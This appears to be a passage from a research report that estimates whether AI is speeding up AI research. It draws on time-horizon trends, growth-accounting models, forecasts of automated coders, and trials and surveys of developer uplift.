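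Epoch does not state whether the five points refer to the 50% or the 80% horizon, but this seems to matter little. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applies the same idea to Anthropic's own version of the index, with a separate fit for each success rate. The predicted horizon of Mythos Preview is 2.1 times that of Claude Opus 4.7 at both rates (40.3 hours against 18.8 at 50%, and 5.5 hours against 2.6 at 80%). The 50% predictions lie beyond the range METR's suite can measure, so they rely on the unchecked assumption that the straight line continues.

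### Which tasks stand for AI research

Any set of tasks that represents AI research should include machine learning work, where the evidence for a speed-up is weaker. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight growth curves to each of four measures and tested how well they predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, the best fit was two separate lines, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. The paper found no speed-up on WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems with five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. WeirdML's data begin only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Even so, Epoch warns that the speed-up may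 not be general, because programming and mathematics are areas where computers can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

METR's suite is the best available proxy for the engineering part of AI research because it contains software and machine learning tasks, has the longest record, and roughly agrees with AISI's cyber results since late 2024. None of the task sets discussed here represents other parts of the research, such as choosing which experiments to run or judging whether a result is believable. METR does not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. A constant factor would not change the doubling time, but if progress were faster on benchmarks than on real research, the measured doubling time would be too short.

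Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. If a project needs skills that improve at both rates, the slower one limits AI's ability to do the project without human help. A shorter doubling time for coding therefore does not necessarily bring automated research much closer. METR similarly argues that the timing of automation across the economy will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires.

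An acceleration threshold should therefore use a separate speed-up ratio for each suite, measured against that suite's own baseline, and count how many suites sped up together. This count also helps identify the cause. Better algorithms found by AI researchers should improve models in many fields, while extra training on one kind of task should improve mostly that kind. GPT-5.5 is an example of narrow improvement. It far exceeded AISI's cyber trend in the spring of 2026, yet its ECI score of 158.7 was 1.5 points below Epoch's trend line for its release date. A rule would have detected a sharp acceleration if it used only cyber tasks, but none if it used only the ECI. A broad speed-up would be stronger evidence of faster research, though more computing power could also cause one.

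## How models link task length to research speed

An AI model's time horizon depends on the computing power, data, staff and ideas that went into it, so a shorter doubling time isn't enough to show how fast researchers are working, even if it appears in many task suites. Economists and forecasters have therefore built models of the research process that connect doubling time to research speed. Some start from a measured fall in the doubling time and work out how much AI must be helping researchers, while others start from the amount of help and work out the doubling time.

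### From a longer horizon to faster work

Thomas Kwa argues in his January note for METR that doubling a model's horizon does not halve the human work. A model with twice the horizon may need a person to step in half as often, but its remaining failures are probably more complex, so each one takes longer to fix. In an invented example, an engineer uses AI for a job that would take eight hours without it. With the older model, the engineer steps in four times for half an hour each and spends another hour on instructions and checking. With the newer model, the engineer steps in only twice, but for 45 minutes each time, and instructions and checking still take an hour. The total falls from 3 hours to 2.5, so doubling the horizon lets the engineer get 1.2 times as much done.

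To convert horizons into a speed-up, Kwa would want to know how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, and how these times vary with task length and the model's horizon. This data could come from coding tool logs or screen recordings, but not from METR's task runs, because the agents in them work alone.

Researchers also do much besides writing code. A July note by METR (2026) combines the two kinds of work in a Cobb-Douglas function, the economists' standard formula for an output that needs several inputs:

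research output = (code produced)^β × (other work produced)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. If β is 0.5 and AI makes coding four times as fast, research output doubles, because 4^0.5 is 2. If β is 0.3, output grows by a factor of only about 1.5. A large gain in coding, which METR's suite mostly measures, therefore becomes a much smaller gain in research, and several more steps link that gain to the doubling time.

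### How much faster researchers must work

Cotra's November 2026 essay starts at the other end, with a company whose overall progress has doubled, and works back to its researchers. Effective compute is a product, so the logarithms of its two factors add up:

total growth = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Let *s* be the share of total growth that algorithms supply at the baseline pace. Set total growth to 1, so that algorithms contribute *s* and training compute contributes 1 − *s*. If total growth doubles while compute growth stays the same, algorithms must contribute 2 − (1 − *s*) = 1 + *s*, which is (1 + *s*)/*s* times their baseline contribution. This factor is 3 when *s* = 0.5 and 2.5 when *s* = 2/3, which gives the range that Cotra uses.

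Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights research labour and experiment compute equally, so with compute fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress therefore requires a ninefold speed-up in labour. To allow for some uncertainty in the size and cause of the algorithmic speed-up, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times instead of 2.5 to 3, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

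Cotra uses "a tenfold speed-up of labour" to mean that researchers live through ten working days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, no matter how many people it hired.

The answer depends on *s*, which nobody outside the companies knows well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the quantities that determine it. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from threefold for the first stage of training alone to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. The table shows the labour needed to double total growth under three combinations of these estimates. It also shows the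 reverse calculation, which starts from researchers who work twice as fast and a horizon that doubled every seven months.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *s* | Labour speed-up needed to double total growth | Doubling time if labour speed doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.42 | 11 times | 6.0 months |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 0.50 | 9 times | 5.8 months |
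| 4.5-fold | 10-fold | 0.60 | 7 times | 5.6 months |

In the middle row, doubling researchers' speed multiplies algorithmic growth by √2, or 1.41. Algorithms account for half of total growth, so the total rises by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 1.21, and the doubling time falls from 7 months to 7/1.21 = 5.8 months. The confidence interval of METR's original trend extends down to about 5.5 months, so a doubling of researchers' speed could go unnoticed. Coding four times faster would have the same small effect if researchers spent half their time on coding.

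Inferring research speed from the doubling time is therefore better for confirming a large speed-up than for giving early warning of a moderate one. By the time AI labour has halved the doubling time, researchers have been working several times faster for a while.

### Why the speed-up has to keep growing

These figures describe the moment when labour speeds up. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new gain in algorithms takes more work, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Companies used to make up for this by adding staff and computing power every year. To hold a faster pace, they need effective labour to grow faster too. Human staff grow at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra therefore raises her estimate for today, after several months of faster progress, to about ten times. She calls this very uncertain, though it is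 close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

A rough check supports her lower starting point better than her higher one. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model with algorithmic efficiency and research effort (labour and experiment compute combined) both tripling each year. On that basis, algorithms can keep growing twice as fast as before only if research effort grows ninefold a year. If experiment compute and staff keep tripling, and labour and compute matter equally, AI's contribution to labour must itself grow ninefold a year. An uplift of 4 would have to reach 10 after five months. If algorithms must grow three times as fast, AI's contribution must grow 81-fold a year, and an uplift of 9 would have to reach 56 in the same five months, which is far more than anyone has reported.

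By the same arithmetic, if AI doubles researchers' speed once and then stops improving, the doubling time drops from 7 months to 5.8 and then drifts back, reaching 6.6 months after a year. The slope eventually returns to normal, but the company stays about two months ahead of where it would have been. A rate trigger could miss this speedup if few models came out while the pace was high. If labour is the cause, a doubling time that stays short for a year or more is evidence that AI's help is still increasing.

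### What the arithmetic assumes

Cotra's square depends on labour and experiment compute being moderately good substitutes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other.

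With equal weights and σ = 2, tripling algorithmic progress takes a sixfold labour speed-up instead of a ninefold one. With σ = 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double algorithmic progress. Total growth would then rise by at most half, so the doubling time could fall from seven months to 4.7 but not to 3.5. In that case, AI labour alone could not meet Anthropic's threshold, and a measured doubling of the pace would have to come partly from something else.

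Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' data, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* leaned towards the pessimistic case. Most said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant AI labour would not produce enormous speed-ups. These are opinions about a hypothetical, though the researchers do wait for experiments in their own work.

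The most important assumption for the time horizon is that its logarithm rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a seven-month doubling time means that each doubling takes 3.6 times as much effective compute as the last. If models reached a stretch where longer tasks were hardly more difficult, this factor might fall to 1.9. The doubling time would then drop to 3.5 months without anyone working faster, and Cotra's calculation would wrongly imply a ninefold labour speed-up.

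The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to test a similar assumption. Cunningham and colleagues put its slope at about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They consider this the best-measured link in their chain because the relationship has looked nearly straight over many orders of magnitude of compute. If compute and algorithms each triple every year, the index should gain 14 points a year, which is what Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. But before April 2024 the index rose by only 8.3 points a year. At the same slope, effective compute would have been growing 3.6-fold a year, which is less than the growth in training compute alone. Either the leading models' compute grew more slowly then, or the same growth in effective compute raised capability less. In the second case, part of the 2024 speed-up came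 from a change in how effort turned into capability.

Splitting growth into compute and algorithms also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that the gains depend on scale. For the first stage of training, algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. In the extreme case, a new algorithm brings no gain until a company has enough compute to use it. Faster research would then produce algorithms the company could not yet benefit from, and the speed-up would appear in the horizon only once the company had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing, and could look for other kinds if it stopped.

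### Rival causes of a shorter doubling time

The pace changed in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and the way companies trained those models suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of training compute, so a company could increase it many times over for little money. Once it uses about as much compute as the rest of training, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If it started at 1% of the rest and that ratio grew tenfold each year, it would catch up in two years.

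If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months during those two years, instead of every seven, it would go through 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4. It would end up 11 times longer than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. Then the seven-month pace would return. A trend line fitted during the boost would satisfy a rule that requires the pace to double, but a line fitted a few years later would show a one-off step.

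In mid-2026 the Epoch index was still climbing at the rate it had reached in late 2024, so the step had not clearly ended. A temporary boost should have been fading by then, but a growing contribution from AI would, by itself, have made the index climb faster. The growing contribution may have been replacing the fading boost. Cotra reports that METR's evaluators at Anthropic drew a similar distinction. They thought several causes may have started the recent acceleration, but that AI's own work probably explains most of why it continues. Outsiders cannot check the role of reinforcement learning, because data on compute since 2024 are scarce and companies have published little on how its results scale.

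Faster growth in spending could also shorten the doubling time. Companies have been growing their staff two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose training compute had been tripling each year and now grows fivefold, while algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The total growth rate rises by a factor of 1.23, and a seven-month doubling time falls to 5.7 months, a slightly larger drop than doubling researchers' speed would cause. A slope measured over one year could not distinguish the two causes. Compute for experiments also matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs. In Cotra's model, doubling experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress exactly as much as doubling researchers' speed.

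AI can also cause a speed-up through spending. Better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips are used to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening within individual firms. They caution that investors, rather than customers, finance most of the spending, so expectations about future models may matter more than current sales. AI would be driving such an acceleration in the ordinary sense, but part (b) of Anthropic's threshold would exclude it.

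### Whether faster research sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, led by the METR economist who warned Kwa about the untimed long tasks, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. With staff, compute and other outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate of AI capabilities would be higher the more capable AI already is. They measure each step of the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%, and multiply the steps:

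return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next proportionally larger, while below 1 the rounds shrink and progress slows unless people keep adding inputs. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set both to triple each year, so the return is 1. The last term is the 6.5 index points from above. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, meaning that one extra point on the Epoch index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made research about 15% more productive.

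Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual speed-up per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped engineers up. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring of 2026. A fourfold speed-up spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

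Their estimate could be too high or too low by enough to matter. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, which is part of research effort. If labour counts for half of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour is a twofold gain in effort, or about 4% per point. But averaging over 16 points understates the recent rate if the gain came late. If nearly all of it came with the last eight points, and labour were the whole of research effort, the figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

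The return to research is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. If effort grows ninefold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the return is 0.5 and the threshold is about 31%.

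A company can cross Anthropic's threshold without passing this test. If AI took over much of the research and doubled the rate of progress, that would meet part (a) even if the loop's product were 0.7, but the speedup would fade unless other inputs grew. The product could also exceed 1 before the rate of progress has doubled. That case is more dangerous, and a doubling time fitted over the previous year would barely reflect it.

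Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total from 1 to 0.55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even eliminating it would only double efficiency, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. AI is likely to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making a program run faster, and least where testing an idea takes a large training run. Growth would then come in spurts, and a trigger could fire during one of them.

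The improvements might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and they think that in the near term a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow kind. METR's task suite is much closer to the narrow kind, so the doubling time measured on it could shorten sharply while broader abilities improved at the usual rate. This bias is useful for detecting runaway AI research, because the narrow abilities speed up further research. It is less useful for a policy like Anthropic's, which refers to aggregate capabilities.

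### Forecasts that start from the horizon

In December 2025, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027 published the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in an attempt to extend the calculation from task length to automated research. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The time horizon entered the model in one place. The forecasters chose a horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, worked out the effective compute needed to reach it, and simulated the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research.

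The resulting date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Changing this parameter moved the date in Kwa's example from 2028 to 2050. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, a target ten doublings away is about eight years of human work. If the next doubling takes four months and every doubling takes the same effective compute, the target is 40 months away. If each doubling takes 10% less than the last, the target is 26 months away, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64 months away. A few years of horizon data are barely enough to distinguish these three cases.

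In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the horizon method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the curve's future shape.

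Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1, so that no help counts as zero, and assume the rest grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028. Forecasts based on the horizon, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, but the same people had chosen the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project conceded they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

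The August update also fixed an error that could affect any model calibrated on recent horizon data. The earlier model assumed that current progress was about as fast as it would have been without AI's help. If AI was already speeding up research, effective compute had been growing faster than the model assumed, so each doubling of the horizon had taken more of it. The earlier model therefore counted AI's help twice, first in the horizon trend and again in the forecast, and predicted the automated coder too early.

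Three months later the forecasters were surprised by how much AI seemed to be speeding up progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Among their August forecasts, even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. The December 2025 model had pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years relative to its predecessor, largely because it expected less acceleration before that point. Its largest error was therefore in the quantity that an acceleration threshold is meant to track. In Cotra's accounting with *s* = 0.5, a 1.7-fold speed-up needs algorithmic growth to rise 2.4-fold and labour to speed up almost sixfold.

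The November update concentrates on a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters reached it by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
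| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. None of the four extrapolations uses the time horizon. The group that had built the most detailed model linking task length to automated research had largely stopped relying on it by the time the acceleration arrived.

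The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them rely on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. The full model's predictions also depend on how quickly the speed-up grew. When the forecasters required its runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well, the predicted dates moved later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the runs they had kept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the forecasters updated in the right direction but should have made much of the change months earlier, and he asks whether their views should depend so much on the exact points on one company's capability graph.

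## What trials and surveys of people working with AI show

Forecasters now extrapolate uplift instead of the time horizon, but uplift is hard to measure because researchers can't observe the same person doing the same job both with and without AI. The best substitute is a randomized trial, which randomly assigns the jobs people do with AI. METR ran one in the first half of 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to two hours, and has struggled to repeat it since. Most later evidence comes from company records and people's own estimates.

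### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had each worked on a large open-source project for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job, and they could on 136 of the 246. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

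Fixing the list before the coin flip prevented a common error. AI can make code longer, or lead people to split one job into several, and a count of lines or finished jobs then rises even if nobody works faster. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. They also took 19% longer to finish, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Nobody had predicted this:

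| Source of the estimate | Change in time per job | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could judge their work in general but misjudged what AI contributed. Screen recordings showed that when using AI they spent less time coding and searching, and more time prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the slowdown was larger on jobs they knew well.

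This result is consistent with the measured time horizons. The average job took these developers two hours. On METR's own code, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and at that ratio the average job would have taken a contractor 10 to 36 hours, far beyond any model's horizon at the time. Becker and colleagues also found early evidence that agents often got the core of a job right but left out tests or documentation, which the developers then had to supply.

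Earlier trials had found a gain. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to an AI assistant that suggested code completions. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The developers were doing their ordinary jobs, and the experiments counted finished tasks instead of timing a fixed list, so the two results can both be right.

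### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 jobs. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), which made them 1.22 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), which made them 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

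The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some jobs because the coin flip might forbid AI. One avoided jobs that would take him 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take four hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them to 3.6 hours and three to one hour, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28.2, a speed-up of 1.42. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial measures 1.11. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably also made people more selective.

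The time spent on a job also became harder to define, because developers started an agent on one job and worked on another while they waited. Counting the full wait makes AI look slow, and leaving it out treats the agent's work as taking no time. Some developers also never finished the jobs they had to do by hand. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and the bias should grow as models improve, because the people and jobs that gain most are the first to drop out. A rate trigger based on repeated trials of this kind would therefore become less sensitive as uplift rose.

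METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last option prevents people from withholding individual tasks but makes it even harder to recruit anyone who depends on AI.

### Output at one company

Company records avoid the recruitment problem because they include everyone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for merging into the shared code) per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

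Some of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company at once. To remove them, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred model is, in simplified form:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + jump on starting AI + gain from accumulated use

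At the level of use in April 2026, the jump adds 0.11 to log output and accumulated use adds 0.27. The total of 0.38 gives the main estimate, e^0.38, or 1.46 times the output. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave gains of 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because the methods treat the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI.

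The developers do not seem to have inflated their numbers. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending, and developers chose when to start using it and how much. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12%, not clearly different from zero, in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

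He and colleagues also tried to find out whether better models had raised output, but they could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. When they inserted a fake model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Their data therefore cannot show how much a doubling of the horizon adds to output, even though the best horizon rose about twelvefold between early 2025 and April 2026.

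### How a gain shrinks on the way to a finished product

A larger study follows output further along the chain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public data from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing AI users with people who use AI privately. Their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, are:

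| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits became a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the two. With equal weights, which are a simplification here, a stage's output is:

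output = (½ × incoming work^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If coding doubles and human effort stays at 1, the next stage's output rises to only 1.21, and the output of one more stage of the same kind rises to 1.09. Even if AI produced unlimited free code, these outputs could not exceed 1.26 and 1.10, because people would still have to review and release the work.

Part of the drop has other causes. Much of the 17-fold rise in lines could be longer code that does the same job, and developers may see no reason to release software more often. Demirer and colleagues could not measure quality directly or observe software that companies use only internally. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months, perhaps because the apps were poor or customers were slow to find them. Slow discovery by customers matters little to a company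 whose product is a better training algorithm, but the earlier bottlenecks still matter.

The gap between lines of code and finished work also weakens an inference about Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If coding is half of a researcher's work, the eightfold rise gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. If useful code had only tripled, the uplift would be √3, or about 1.7.

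A company can speed up code review by having people do less of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of merged changes did not become more common, although counting reversals would miss slower damage to the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the median review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI than for others. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific accounts. If AI companies relax human review in the same way, research can speed up without any improvement in their models.

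### What people say about their own speed-up

The largest uplift figures come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), two of its reasons are that staff answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

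METR's own trial gives another reason to doubt people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. After weeks of working on the tasks, developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without it. People remember how hard a task felt, and some of the developers said AI made work less tiring. They also never see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

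That error was a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the figure of 12 would fall to 8, which is still within the four to nine times that growth accounting requires for overall progress to double. But the factor may be different for them. Errors can grow with uplift, because people with better tools take on work they would never have done by hand.

Measuring uplift by time saved can overstate the value of the extra work. An engineer whose main job takes eight hours without AI might finish it in four with AI, then spend the other four on small tools that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Measured by time saved, the day contains 48 hours of work, a sixfold uplift. But if the small tools are worth no more than four hours of the main job, the day is worth at most 12 hours, an uplift of at most 1.5. Epoch AI's study of the public code behind OpenAI's Codex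 agent has the same problem. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work.

Survey answers differ depending on whether people consider speed or value. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

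Self-reports can also understate the risk. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, its coarse questions and their framing. The same objections apply to such surveys when staff report a large uplift.

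Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic's earlier fourfold productivity figure but defends careful surveys of staff and managers as one of the best ways to measure uplift from models that outsiders cannot use. If a company asked the same people the same question about each new model, and the errors in their answers stayed about the same, it could at least learn whether uplift was rising.

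### Whether uplift has followed the horizon

Set against the best public horizons of the time, the estimates rise in the expected order:

| Evidence | Period | Best public 50% horizon | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | 1–2 hours | 0.84 times the speed |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 3.6–5.3 hours | 1.22 times the speed |
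| Pull requests at one company | April 2026 | About 12 hours | 1.46 times the output |
| Slack polls at Anthropic | October 2026 | About a working week | 12 times the productivity, self-reported |

Uplift has probably risen, but the rows cover different people and measures, so they do not form a trend line. Even METR's two trials are hard to compare, since only 10 of the 16 developers returned and the confidence intervals overlap. The measured gains are small relative to the growth in the time horizon. An increase from one hour to 12 is 3.6 doublings, so a 1.46-fold increase in output is about 11% per doubling, and the uncorrected 2.09-fold increase is about 23%. But in the polls, uplift doubled over a few months in which the best horizon may have doubled only once.

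Gains might jump once agents can finish whole jobs. Anthropic's staff might also benefit more because they have stronger models and far more computing power, or they might be overestimating their gains. The trials and company records do not distinguish between these explanations, because they predate the models covered by the polls and include only developers of ordinary software. Pull requests are also a poor measure of research progress, since a research result may depend on choosing the right experiment and waiting days for it to run.

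An AI company could run a better test on its own staff by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their research results with other teams'. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research would be a natural starting point. But the gain that He and colleagues measured took about nine months of use to reach a doubling, so a two-week comparison would capture little more than the first jump.

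## What measurements inside AI companies show

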